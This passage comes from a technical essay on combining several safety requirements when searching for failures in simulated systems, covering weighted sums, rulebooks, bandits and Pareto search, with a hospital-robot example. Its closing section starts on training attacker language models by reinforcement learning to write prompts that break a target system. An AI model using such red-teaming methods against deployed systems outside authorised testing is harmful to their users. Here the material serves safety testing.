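| metres and °F | 0.10 | 36 | 360 |
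| shares of 2 m and 60 °C | 0.05 | 0.333 | 6.7 |
| shares of 5 m and 60 °C | 0.02 | 0.333 | 16.7 |

Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres doesn't change whether avoiding collisions matters more than protecting the motor. The last two rows show that normalization doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of the weights then depends on the chosen ranges. If an engineer considers clearance "twice as important" and sets the weights to 2 and 1, then each centimetre counts as much as 0.6 °C with the 2 m range, but only 0.24 °C with the 5 m range.

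Small changes in weight can change which test ranks as nearer to failure. With equal weights and the 2 m and 60 °C ranges, test B ranks as nearer than test A because its sum is slightly lower, but raising the clearance weight by about 4% reverses the order. Large weights don't make the sum reliable either. Test C violates clearance while its motor stays cool, and it gets a negative score only if clearance has more than about 27 times the motor's weight. If the shortfall were 1 cm instead of 5 cm, the ratio would have to exceed 133.

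When scores are combined by taking their minimum, weights can have the opposite of the intended effect. Doubling the clearance margin raises A's score from 0.05 to 0.10, which makes the near miss look safer and the search less likely to pursue it. To make the search focus on clearance before a violation occurs, the engineers would have to shrink its positive margins.

### Asking people for the rates

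Munda and Nardo recommend the trade-off method, which infers weights from comparisons instead of asking people how important each requirement is. A person compares two options that differ on only two variables, and one value is adjusted until the person is indifferent between them. For the robot, the team could compare a round with 0.60 m of clearance and the motor at 50 °C to a second round with 0.70 m of clearance. The team then decides how hot the motor would have to be in the second round for the two to be equally worrying. If the team answers 70 °C, then 10 cm of clearance is worth 20 °C. With ranges of 2 m and 60 °C and weights that add up to 1, clearance gets a weight of 0.87 and motor temperature gets 0.13. For four requirements, the team needs to make three such comparisons.

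Repeating the question from a different starting point can show whether the trade-off stays the same. In a weighted sum, 10 cm is worth 20 °C everywhere, but the team may think that 10 cm hardly matters when the robot is already 2 m away. In that case no set of weights fits their judgement, and they need curved harm functions like those described earlier.

In swing weighting, another method from decision analysis, the team compares whole ranges. It imagines a round in which every requirement is at the bottom of its range and picks the one it would most like to move to the top. The team gives that swing 100 points and rates the others against it. If moving clearance from its limit to 2 m beyond gets 100 points and cooling the motor from 80 °C to 20 °C gets 15, the ratio is again 6.7. Naming the ranges in the question helps prevent the mistake that Munda and Nardo describe. If someone later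 extends the clearance range to 5 m, the motor's swing should get only 6 points, so the team has to rate the swings again.

These questions are uncomfortable when the harms differ in kind. For example, a safety team might have to decide how many centimetres of clearance it would give up to prevent one disclosed record. Munda and Nardo also point out that the trade-off method needs at least an interval scale and scores without uncertainty. The speech grades are not on an interval scale, and the robot's scores are uncertain because its simulations are noisy.

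### Refusing to set a price

There are good reasons to refuse such questions. A patient whose record leaks doesn't benefit when the robot gives someone else more space. A hospital may have a legal duty to protect both privacy and physical safety, and no authority to trade one for the other. The answers may also be unstable, and a weight of 0.87 looks precise even if half the team would have chosen 0.60.

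The usual reply is that a limited search budget forces a team to set priorities anyway. If a team has 1,000 simulated rounds and its signal directs 900 of them towards near-collisions, only 100 are left for other requirements, such as protecting patient records, whether or not the team discussed that split. Adding up the raw margins is also a choice of weights, since it gives each margin a weight of one.

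This reply is right that a team has to allocate its effort, but doing so commits the team to less than setting an exchange rate between harms would. A sensible allocation also depends on how hard each kind of failure is to find, so giving clearance 900 rounds doesn't imply that collisions are nine times as bad as disclosures. Dividing the rounds also doesn't let a low motor temperature offset a collision within a single test. A team could reasonably refuse to set an exchange rate between harms and still agree on how to divide its rounds.

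### How much a weight can change a search

Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, measured the effect of a weight directly. Their testing framework, ATheNA, minimizes

p × automatic score + (1 − p) × hand-written score.

The automatic score is the signal temporal logic (STL) robustness of a requirement. The hand-written score is based on an engineer's guess about which inputs cause trouble. For a car's speed limit, it could be the average braking minus the average throttle, which steers the search towards hard acceleration. In the paper's example, both scores lie between −1 and 1, and only the automatic score determines whether a test has failed.

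One experiment tested seven values of the weight p, from 0 to 1, on 39 cases, each a requirement paired with a set of allowed inputs. Each combination of value and case was searched 50 times, with up to 300 simulations per search. In 34 of the 39 cases, changing the weight changed the share of searches that found a failure, by 2 to 62 percentage points and by 23.6 on average. In the other five cases, either every search found a failure or none did.

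The success rate changed most for a requirement that limits a car's speed when its engine speed stays low. Searches succeeded 34% of the time with the hand-written score alone, 88% with the automatic score alone, and 96% with two of the mixtures. For a requirement that fourth gear stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, 62% of searches succeeded with the hand-written score and 4% with the automatic one, probably because robustness gives little guidance about gears. In one case with a line of cars, searches found failures only at p = 0.5 (three of 50) and p = 0.6 (one of 50).

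Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the weight had no effect and half of all searches succeeded, the best and worst of seven groups of 50 would still differ by about 19 points on average. Differences of around 60 points are far too large to be due to chance.

No value of p was best in all 34 cases. In 18 of them, only mixtures reached the highest rate. The hand-written score alone was best in four and the automatic score alone in one. In the remaining 11, one of the single scores tied with a mixture. A fixed p of 0.5 beat each single score by about 8 points on average. Choosing the best p for each case raised the average gain to about 12 points, but Formica and colleagues chose those values using the same runs they compared, which inflates the gain.

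Both scores in this experiment serve the same requirement, so a bad weight only makes failures to meet it harder to find. When weights balance different requirements, a bad weight could also determine which kinds of failure the search finds. The study is only indirect evidence of that effect, but it shows that a weight can matter a great deal even when both scores have the same aim.

### Rulebooks

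Munda and Nardo conclude that weights can express importance only if a good score on one requirement can't compensate for a bad score on another. Each requirement's weight can then count as votes for whichever test does worse on it, regardless of the size of the difference. They note that with more than two options, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With only two requirements, the one with more weight wins every disagreement, so the weights reduce to a strict priority.

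Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 for self-driving cars, state such priorities directly. A rulebook consists of a set of rules, a measure of how badly the system violated each one, and a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) distinguishes three relations between rules. One rule can have strict priority over another, as avoiding collisions does over using turn signals correctly. Two rules can also be incomparable, such as protecting property and protecting animals, or equal in rank, such as staying on the drivable area and respecting the lane direction.

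In a red-teaming search, test x is at least as bad as test y if, for every rule that y violates more than x does, x violates some higher-priority rule more than y does. If x is at least as bad as y but y is not at least as bad as x, then x is strictly worse.

Suppose the hospital ranks clearance and patient records above motor temperature and speech, but ranks neither of the first two above the other. In a new round, Test R, the robot discloses a patient record but does nothing else wrong.

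| Test | Clearance violation | Record disclosed | Motor violation | Speech violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 grades |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D has the larger speech violation, but C has the larger clearance violation, and clearance outranks speech. C is therefore at least as bad as D. No rule outranks clearance, so D can't also be at least as bad as C, which makes C strictly worse. C and R can't be ranked because each is worse than the other on a top rule, so a search has to keep both.

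The method compares clearance only with clearance and speech only with speech, so it needs no conversion rate between the two and works with ordinal grades. It avoids the impossibility theorem for unit-free rankings because it leaves some pairs unranked and an arbitrarily small violation can determine the ranking of others.

If the rulebook contains no priorities, this is the Pareto comparison, in which one test is worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every rule and worse on at least one. If every rule has its own rank, the comparison is lexicographic, so each rule only breaks ties in the rules above it. Ties between violations are common, unlike ties between margins, because every test that meets a rule scores zero on it. Lower rules can therefore affect the comparison, but tests that violate no rule all tie. Tests A and B both score zero on all four rules, so the rulebook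 can't guide the search before the first violation.

### Searching with a rulebook in VerifAI

VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that tests AI-based systems in simulation. Its users write a monitor that returns one score per rule and set priorities with a graph, where an arrow from one rule to another means that the first outranks the second. The example on the documentation's *Multi-Objective Falsification* page has one rule for each of several nearby cars, requiring a distance of at least 5 m from that car.

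*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

1. The program divides the range of each input, such as a car's starting position, into buckets and samples each bucket once.
2. After each simulation, it records which rules the system violated, ignoring by how much.
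3. It adds this set of violated rules to a list unless a set already there outranks it. It also deletes any set that the new one outranks, along with the counts attached to it.
4. For the next test, it picks the bucket with the highest score for each input. The score combines how often the bucket led to a set still on the list with a bonus of √(2 ln t / T), where t is the number of simulations so far and T is the number of times the program has tried the bucket.

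The bonus makes the program return to buckets it has rarely tried.

To test this, they sent several cars into an intersection alongside the car under test, which had to stay at least 5 m from each of five others. The search tried to violate all five of these rules in one simulation. With a full or partial order, it violated four rules when it ran one simulation at a time and all five when it ran several in parallel. With no order, it violated three rules one at a time and four in parallel. A different search method used only one combined score and counted a test as a failure only if it violated all five rules. It found no failures.

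The order probably helped by giving the search intermediate goals on the way to a joint failure. It can't have helped by showing which rules mattered more, because the five rules were identical except for the car they referred to. Viswanadha and colleagues report only one result per setting, so a difference of one rule may also be due to chance.

### Priorities that change during a test

A fixed order is sometimes wrong for part of a test. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. Staying in the lane should come first until the car gets close to the obstacle, when avoiding it should take priority. Once the car has passed, the obstacle rule no longer applies. In another of the paper's scenarios, a household robot must keep away from a person while it fetches a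 box and then approach the same person to deliver it. The hospital robot has the same problem whenever it hands over a meal.

A dynamic rulebook divides each simulation into segments, each with its own rules and priorities. In the main version of the method, each segment also has its own search.

The 2021 method deletes what it has learned about lesser failures whenever it finds a worse one. The new method instead gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and adds up the weights of the violated rules. With five rules in a strict order, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A test that violates only the top rule scores 16 and outranks one that violates the other four, which scores 15. Buckets that produce a lesser failure still get some reward.

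This turns the priority order back into a weighted sum, and the sum compares rules that the rulebook did not rank against each other. In the hospital's rulebook, clearance and records each have two rules below them, so each has a weight of 4. If the engineers add a battery rule below clearance but not below records, clearance's weight doubles to 8. A disclosed record then counts half as much as a clearance violation, although nobody has compared the two.

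In the first segment of the obstacle scenario, 31.3% of tests violated a rule with the dynamic rulebook, compared with 5.7% with a single fixed one. The new search also had a higher average score than the 2021 search in eight of ten segments. That comparison somewhat favours the new search, which was built to increase this score. The score also doesn't measure how severe each violation is. In a lane-change scenario, tests from the 2021 search violated two of the four distance and progress rules more severely on average, despite their lower scores.

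### Whether people agree with the order

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders. To make the choice manageable, it sorts the rules into groups and ranks the groups. Rules that directly protect road users come first, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road. Progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can reorder whole groups, for example to let an ambulance drive against traffic.

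The researchers compared this rulebook with human judgements about pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. It agreed with the majority preference for 80.9% of pairs, compared with 82.3% for a random forest trained on such judgements. The median annotator agrees with the overall preference about 84% of the time. The rulebook's agreement rose to about 86% when the researchers chose a separate rule order for each scenario, but some improvement was likely because they fitted those orders to the same judgements.

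In one case, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the default rulebook ranked swerving for more clearance above holding course. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the violation. A patient who steps towards the hospital robot creates the same situation, and no fixed ranking of clearance can express who was responsible.

The definitions of the rules also matter. Classifying nearby cars by the direction the tested car was facing, instead of by its future path, changed which rule decided the comparison for 251 pairs of paths, but changed the preferred path for only 23 of them.

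They then searched for failures by two simulated drivers in 227 scenarios, with 30 tests per scenario. Depending on the driver and the type of scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of tests violated at least one rule. One driver violated every applicable rule at least once, and the other violated all but one in each type of scenario. The search could clearly find violations of low-priority rules, but these rules include staying in lane and driving smoothly, which a driver can easily violate. They did not compare the results with a search that ignored priorities.

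### The cost of strict priority

The hospital's rulebook places the rule that the robot stay 0.5 m from people above its rules on motor temperature and threats, and no violation of a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one. A round in which the robot comes within 0.49 m of someone therefore ranks above one in which its motor reaches 150 °C or it threatens a patient, even though the 1 cm shortfall may be harmless.

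Strict priority can also keep a search away from low-priority failures. Suppose VerifAI's 2021 method finds test C first. When it later runs test D, C outranks D, so D's buckets earn no reward. A round that violates both clearance and speech outranks C and earns a reward. The search therefore favours rounds in which the robot insults someone while crowding them over rounds in which it insults someone from across the room. The exploration bonus may still lead the search to an insult from across the room, which a direct check of each requirement would then report. None of the three VerifAI studies measured how many low-priority failures a search misses this way.

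One remedy is to set a threshold for each rule. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule an acceptable level of risk and counts only the excess, so that lower rules can influence the choice once a higher rule is good enough. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the same idea to choose how a car should merge onto a highway. Both papers use thresholds to find safe behaviour, but a search for failures could use them too. If the hospital ignores clearance violations of up to 5 cm when ranking tests, C's excess is zero and D becomes the worse failure. However, a 6 cm violation would still outrank any remark, so the threshold only changes how large a violation must be to do so. Some attacker models are trained with a related method, in which one reward is given only when another passes a threshold.

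Another option is to add a tolerance. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) counts one route as worse than another on a rule only if its violation is more than 1 + ε times as large. In the paper's example, violations of 1.9 and 1 on the top rule no longer decide the comparison when ε is 1. The paper introduced the tolerance to speed up route planning, and it made the search more than a hundred times faster. The tolerance wouldn't help with C and D, because D's clearance violation is zero and any multiple of zero is zero, so C's 5 cm would decide the comparison however large ε is.

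## Searching the requirements separately instead of combining them

Combined scores and priority orders both require someone to decide how the requirements compare before the search starts. Searching the requirements separately can put off much of that decision. The monitor returns every margin after each run, so the program can try to violate the clearance limit for a while, then switch to the motor limit, judging each attempt only by the margin it is trying to lower. A person or rule still has to decide how many runs each requirement gets.

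### The scale problem

Falsification researchers use the term "scale problem" for what happens when margins of very different sizes meet in one formula. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, give the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). In other words, at every moment either the engine speed is at most 4,000 or the road speed is above 20. The margin at each moment is

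max(4,000 − engine speed, road speed − 20).

A violation needs a fast engine in a slow car. Suppose the engine turns at 3,000 rpm and the car travels at 60. The engine is 1,000 below its limit and the car is 40 above its limit. The margin is the larger of the two, 1,000, so braking to 30 doesn't change it. Road speed starts to matter only above 3,960 rpm, where the engine part drops below 40. Until then, only raising the engine speed reduces the margin, but this usually makes the car go faster, and a violation needs a slow car. If someone records revolutions per hour instead, the engine limit becomes 240,000, and road speed has no effect until the engine reaches about 3,999 rpm.

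According to Zhang and colleagues, most requirements in industry have this form, in which a trigger must always lead to a countermeasure. They add that replacing the minimum and maximum with products and sums doesn't help, and they doubt that any fixed set of operations would.

### A bandit that chooses what to attack

Their solution never puts the two margins into one formula. It treats the parts of the requirement as the slot machines in a multi-armed bandit problem. VerifAI's sampler uses a bandit to choose inputs, whereas this one chooses which part to attack. For a requirement of the form "P and Q", the program repeats four steps:

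1. The bandit picks P or Q.
2. An optimizer proposes a test, using only the earlier tests aimed at that part and their margins for it.
3. The program runs the test and computes the margin of that part alone.
4. If the margin is negative, the search stops, because violating one part violates the whole. Otherwise the program updates the part's reward.

The reward measures relative progress:

(largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far.

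Both margins come from tests aimed at the part in question, and the reward is 0 before the first attempt. Suppose a search on the hospital robot has lowered the clearance margin from 1.00 m to 0.80 m and the motor margin from 30 °C to 12 °C. The rewards are 0.20 and 0.60, so the motor looks more promising. In centimetres and Fahrenheit the margins fall from 100 to 80 and from 54 to 21.6, and the rewards are still 0.20 and 0.60. Changing a unit multiplies every margin by the same constant k, which cancels:

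(k · largest − k · latest) / (k · largest) = (largest − latest) / largest.

The formula suits margins, which have a fixed zero at the limit, but not raw temperatures, because adding a constant to its inputs would change the result. It works badly for the robot's speech because only grades 1 and 2 pass, with margins of +1 and 0, so the reward is either 0 or 1 until a violation occurs. If the first attempt gets a grade 2, the largest margin is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

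The reward still compares requirements, since halving the clearance margin earns as much as halving the motor margin. It also favours a search that happened to start from a very safe test, because that search has more room to improve. But these flaws affect only how the program divides its runs among the requirements. Once it has chosen a requirement, no other margin can mask that requirement's margin.

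A program that always picked the part with the higher reward could abandon a requirement just because it yielded little reward at first. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard remedies. ε-greedy usually picks the part with the best average reward but occasionally picks at random. UCB1 adds a bonus for neglected parts to the average reward and picks the part with the highest total. VerifAI's sampler gives neglected inputs a similar bonus. UCB1 did slightly better than ε-greedy.

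To violate a requirement of the form "P or Q", both parts have to fail at the same moment, so the program measures the chosen part only when the other part already fails. In the car example, it would try to lower the road speed while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. Any negative value then means the whole requirement is violated. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, there is nothing to measure, so the method assumes that each part is fairly easy to violate on its own.

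### What happened when the units changed

Zhang and colleagues compared the bandit with Breach, an established falsification tool that minimizes ordinary robustness, using the same optimizer for both. The systems were a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller, and a neural network that controls a magnet's height. To imitate a change of unit, the researchers multiplied one of a system's outputs and its limit by the same power of ten, which doesn't change which tests fail. They did this for 15 specifications at four scales each, with 30 trials per version.

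One specification required a car to keep its speed below 134 and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. The table shows how many of the 30 trials found a violation.

| Speed and its limit multiplied by | Breach | Bandit with UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

Multiplying speed by 10 made Breach much worse, even though it is roughly what a careful engineer would do to bring speed and engine speed to a similar size. Zhang and colleagues report that Breach's average over this family of specifications fell from 14.1 successes to 0.4. The first figure averages eight versions with different speed limits, and the second only five of the harder ones. On those five, Breach averaged 11.2 before rescaling, so the drop is still almost total. The bandit averaged 27.6 on the rescaled versions with UCB1 and 28.4 with ε-greedy.

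The researchers monitored Breach and found out why. The car couldn't break the engine limit, so it could fail only by exceeding the speed limit. With speed multiplied by 10, the minimum often came from the engine, so Breach kept searching for engine violations that didn't exist.

The first row of the table fits this explanation. When speed is divided by 100, its margin is at most 1.34, so the minimum is nearly always the speed margin, and speed is the limit that can be broken. Breach then averaged 29.6 successes on the five versions, about the same as the bandit's 29.4. So the experiment doesn't show that rescaling is harmful in general. The best scale was very unequal and happened to favour the right requirement, but an engineer who doesn't yet know which limits can be broken has no way to choose it.

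This was the study's only "and" specification, which matters because the robot's four requirements are also joined by "and". The other ten were of the "or" type. With the original units, the bandit averaged more successes than Breach on all 11, with differences ranging from less than one to about 14 out of 30 trials. Hard violations were still difficult to find. On the hardest version for the fuel controller, the bandit succeeded in four to seven of 30 trials, depending on the scale, and Breach in zero to seven.

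### More than two requirements

Zhang and colleagues' method handles only two parts, but the robot has four requirements. Peltomäki and Porres describe minBO, a method that Mathesen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for any number of requirements. It fits a separate statistical model to each margin and uses each model to find the test with the largest expected improvement on the lowest margin found so far. It then runs the most promising of these tests. minBO did at least as well as a similar method that used only the lowest margin from each test, and significantly better where the margins had different scales.

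Peltomäki and Porres replaced the statistical models with neural networks, one to generate tests and another to predict their margins. They compared three versions on an artificial system with three inputs and three requirements. Each search had 80 runs, the first 20 of them random. They repeated each search 50 times.

| Version | Searches that found a violation |
|---|---|
| One pair of networks, trained on the minimum | 16 of 50 |
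| A pair for each requirement | 39 of 50 |
| A pair for each requirement, with a bandit choosing which to use | 46 of 50 |

Two of the requirements can mislead the search, as the engine limit did in the car experiment. Their margins can fall as low as 5 but never below zero, and they are lowest outside the small region where the third requirement fails. Separating the requirements more than doubled the success rate for the same number of runs. The bandit's further gain is less certain (p = 0.05). The bandit also saves computing time because, after a warm-up period, the program trains one pair of networks per step instead of three.

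After each run, this bandit records which requirement had the lowest raw margin. It picks requirements in proportion to how often each has been lowest, rather than by relative progress, so its choices depend on the units. If the robot's clearance is in metres and its motor temperature in °C, clearance will almost always be lowest, and the bandit will rarely choose the motor. The last step of minBO has a similar weakness because it compares expected improvements in different units. Relative progress would be a safer reward in both cases.

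A combined score can also do well when the tests suit the system. On a three-part requirement for the car, with a rescaling that Peltomäki and Porres wrote by hand, the version with one pair of networks needed an average of 22.8 runs to find a violation, compared with a published figure of 68.7 for minBO. They attribute the gap to the network that generates tests. After its first round of training, it tends to propose nearly constant throttle and brake, and such inputs break those requirements easily.

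Competitions have produced little evidence on this question. ARCH-COMP, an annual event for verification tools, has a falsification category, whose latest results are in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* describes the competition's goal as finding a single failing test for a single requirement. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares tools in the same way, reporting successes and simulations separately for each benchmark. On one benchmark, the tools that succeeded at all had between one and ten successful runs. Such results can help an engineer choose a tool for a particular requirement, but they don't show how well a tool divides a budget among several.

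### Pareto search and where scale returns

A search can also work on all requirements at once without adding their margins or taking the minimum. In Pareto search, one test dominates another if none of its margins is higher and at least one is lower. The program keeps the tests that no other test dominates, called the Pareto front.

Consider only the robot's clearance and motor margins.

| Test | Clearance margin | Motor margin |
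|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 m | 30 °C |
| B | 1.00 m | 2 °C |
| C | −0.05 m | 40 °C |
| D | 0.70 m | 25 °C |
| N | 0.01 m | 40 °C |
| X | −0.05 m | −10 °C |

X is left out for now. C dominates N because they have the same motor margin and C has a lower clearance margin. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, so the program keeps all four. This avoids masking, since B's hot motor keeps it in the set even though A and C come much closer to people.

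Dominance depends only on which of two tests has the lower margin on each requirement. Any strictly increasing function preserves that order, so each requirement can have its own function without changing the front. The engineers could switch to Fahrenheit, square the positive margins or relabel the speech grades, and the front would contain the same tests. The function must be strictly increasing because, for example, one that scores every violation as 0 would make a slight violation of the clearance limit tie with a collision.

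A drawback of dominance is that it leaves many pairs of tests unranked. If the margins were independent, the chance that one of two random tests dominates the other would be 1/2 with two requirements, 1/8 with four and about 1/500 with ten. With many requirements, almost every test ends up on the Pareto front, so the search needs another criterion for choosing which tests to keep.

In the widely used genetic algorithm NSGA-II, that tie-breaker is crowding distance. NSGA-II sorts the tests into fronts and fills the next generation from the best front down. When a front doesn't fit, it takes the tests in the least crowded regions first, which keeps the set varied. A test's crowding distance is usually the sum, over all margins, of the gap between its two neighbours on that margin divided by the margin's range on the front. The tests at the two ends of each margin get an infinite distance, so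 NSGA-II picks them first.

This formula uses the sizes of the gaps, so scale matters again. If only three of A, B, C and D fit, B and C are kept because they are at the ends, and the last place goes to whichever of A and D has the larger distance. A's neighbours are C and D on both margins, so its distance is 0.75/1.05 + 15/38 = 1.11. D's is 0.90/1.05 + 28/38 = 1.59, so D is kept. But the engineers might put clearance through a saturating curve, tanh(m / 0.2 m), because differences far from the limit hardly matter to them. The front would stay the same, but A's distance would become 1.39 and D's 1.17, so A would be kept instead.

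Changing metres to centimetres has no such effect, because dividing by the range cancels the unit. But the range is calculated from the tests on the front, as in min-max normalization, so one extreme test can change which of the others survive.

### FITEST and one test for each objective

The hospital needs at least one test that breaks each limit, if such a test exists. It has little use for a test that comes moderately close to breaking all of them, so a varied set of compromises may not suit safety testing. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm called FITEST based on this idea.

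For each objective it has not yet reached, FITEST keeps the test that has come closest. When a test reaches an objective, FITEST archives the test and removes the objective from the search. If each of the robot's requirements were an objective, FITEST would archive C for clearance and D for speech. The search would then continue with B, which is closest to overheating, and with whatever test looked most promising for the patient record. FITEST needs no exchange rate because it compares clearance only with clearance and motor temperature only with motor temperature.

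The researchers tested two versions of a self-driving system with four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These features can issue conflicting commands, for example when cruise control accelerates while pedestrian protection brakes, and a separate component decides which command the car follows. The researchers wanted to find safety violations caused by that component's decisions.

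They set one objective for every combination of a safety requirement and a branch in the component's code. Each objective has a score from 0 to 3 that falls in stages:

- Above 2, the test has not yet executed the branch.
- Between 1 and 2, it has executed the branch, but the component has not replaced a feature's command with a less safe one.
- Between 0 and 1, the component has done so, but the car has not violated the requirement.
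- At 0, the test has met all three conditions.

Over 20 runs of 12 hours each, the search found an average of 5.9 failures in one version of the system and 7.2 in the other. Without the middle stage it found 2.1 and 2.8, and with code coverage alone it found 0.4 and 1.8. The engineers who built the system checked four randomly chosen failures and confirmed that they were real and previously unknown.

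The experiment used the same algorithm for all three sets of objectives, so it shows the value of the staged score but not of keeping the objectives separate. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues didn't compare FITEST with other many-objective algorithms. They say they kept its population small because each simulation can take minutes, and an earlier algorithm of the same type, with its default population of 50, took more than 24 hours to complete ten generations.

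### How well Pareto search covers the failures

One failing test per requirement may not be enough to fix a system. A robot might crowd patients both when it turns a corner and when it reverses, and the two faults could have different causes. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that Pareto search is poorly suited to finding all the regions where a system fails.

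They argue that a search that converges on the Pareto front leaves most of the failing region unexplored, because the front has fewer dimensions than the region. With two margins, the failing tests fill an area, and the front is at most a curve along its edge. With m margins, the region has m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1. This happens in the robot example when test X joins the set. X dominates A, B, C and D, so it becomes the only test on the front, and the search is less likely to keep the single failure C.

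The argument applies at least as strongly to a combined score, since a search that minimizes one number typically converges on a single point. It doesn't show what happens in practice, because a search also finds failures on its way to the front. Sorokin and colleagues therefore counted all failures from every generation in their experiments.

One experiment tested an automated parking system with a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. A test fails if the car is too close and too fast at the closest approach. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. The researchers first ran a grid of 15,625 tests to locate the failures, which took about 43 hours. They then measured the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure a search had found. The table gives averages over ten runs of 2,000 tests, and lower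 numbers mean better coverage.

| Search method | Lenient definition of failure (3.6% of the grid) | Strict definition (0.4% of the grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO, a swarm-based Pareto search | 0.106 | 0.451 |
| NSGA-II with extra rewards for variety | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.438 |

In one run with the lenient definition of a parking failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were clustered. Random search also covered the failures better in a second experiment, which altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier. With the strict definition of a parking failure, random search's lead over the two versions of NSGA-II could be due to chance.

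Failures were fairly common in these experiments, making up 0.4% to 26.6% of the grid. If only one test in a million failed, 2,000 random tests would almost certainly find nothing. Even in these experiments, random search found only ten failures in one run under the strict definition, compared with 111 for NSGA-II. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that Pareto search is better for finding individual failures. They didn't test a search guided by a combined score, so their results give no reason to prefer one.

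*TESTNAV* reports a better result for Pareto search, but its goal is to find the Pareto front itself. It looks for combinations of image, text or code corruptions that hurt a model's performance while leaving the input recognizable, and the front contains the best compromises between these two aims. Four kinds of corruption at six levels each give only 1,296 combinations, so the researchers could test them all and check how quickly each method found the true front.

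TESTNAV, which uses NSGA-II, found the whole front up to 2.15 times sooner than the other methods that found all of it. But when the share of the front found was averaged over the course of the search, TESTNAV came first in only three of eight comparisons. A search guided by the minimum of the two scores won the other five. The researchers suggest that Pareto search helps most when the front is broad. This roughly fits the results, although TESTNAV lost on the front with the most members, 30. The comparison somewhat favours TESTNAV, because the researchers tuned its settings on the same benchmarks and reused them for the rival genetic algorithm instead of tuning it separately.

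Searching for damage alone found the front more slowly than random search. A search on one objective goes to one end of the front and stays there. This is a problem if the goal is to find a set of compromises, but not if the goal is to break one particular limit.

### Sharing out the runs

Suppose the hospital can run 1,000 simulated rounds. The simplest plan is four separate searches of 250 rounds each. This plan doesn't require comparing margins, and no requirement can take rounds from another. The program still checks every round against all four requirements, so it will report a collision that happens during the motor search. But the split is fixed. If a typical search needs 400 rounds to overheat the motor, the plan will probably miss that failure, even if the clearance search succeeded after 20 rounds and left 230 unused.

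FITEST's archive solves this by removing requirements that the search has already broken. A bandit can move runs even earlier, as soon as one search makes faster progress than the others. But a bandit that rewards progress gives too few runs to the patient record requirement, because a yes/no requirement shows no progress until it fails. Suppose UCB1, with the same bonus formula as VerifAI's sampler, chooses between two requirements. If the clearance search averages a reward of 0.9 and the search for disclosures earns nothing, disclosures get only about 13 of the first 1,000 choices. Reserving a minimum number of rounds for each requirement would prevent this.

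Zhang and colleagues' bandit also stops at the first violation. A hospital that wants to know whether all four requirements can be violated would have to let the search continue and drop each requirement once the bandit finds a violation of it, as FITEST does.

### When separate searches miss joint failures

A search guided by one margin doesn't favor tests that also keep the others low. Suppose the robot hits people only when its motor is above 75 °C, because the heat weakens its brakes. If a clearance search starts from test A, with the motor at 50 °C, heating the motor won't reduce the clearance until the motor is hot enough to affect the brakes. The motor search may well heat the motor, but it can do so in an empty corridor. Each search could use all 250 of its rounds without testing a hot motor near people.

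FITEST has the same gap if its objectives are single requirements. Once C is in the archive, a test that crowds a patient while the motor is heating up gets credit only for the motor. Pareto search is better suited to this case, because a test that is fairly low on both margins can stay on the Pareto front. The parking failures were joint failures, since the car had to be both close and fast. NSGA-II found nearly five times as many of them as random search did in the run with the lenient definition.

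Engineers who suspect a particular combination can make it a separate objective. The "or" method of Zhang and colleagues does this for two conditions at the same moment. For the robot, it would lower the clearance margin only while the motor is too hot, and it needs no common scale for metres and degrees. FITEST's staged scores do something similar for conditions that build on one another. The number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four requirements to 190 for 20, so engineers would have to choose which pairs are worth a search.

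## Combining scores when an attacker model is trained by reinforcement learning

The searches described so far use scores to pick the next test, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to train the attacker, a language model that writes prompts for the target system. Each prompt receives a reward, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those with the highest rewards. Training maximizes the reward, so the reward is a search signal with its sign flipped. If the reward formula favours one kind of failure, the trained attacker will keep producing that kind, even on systems it wasn't trained against.

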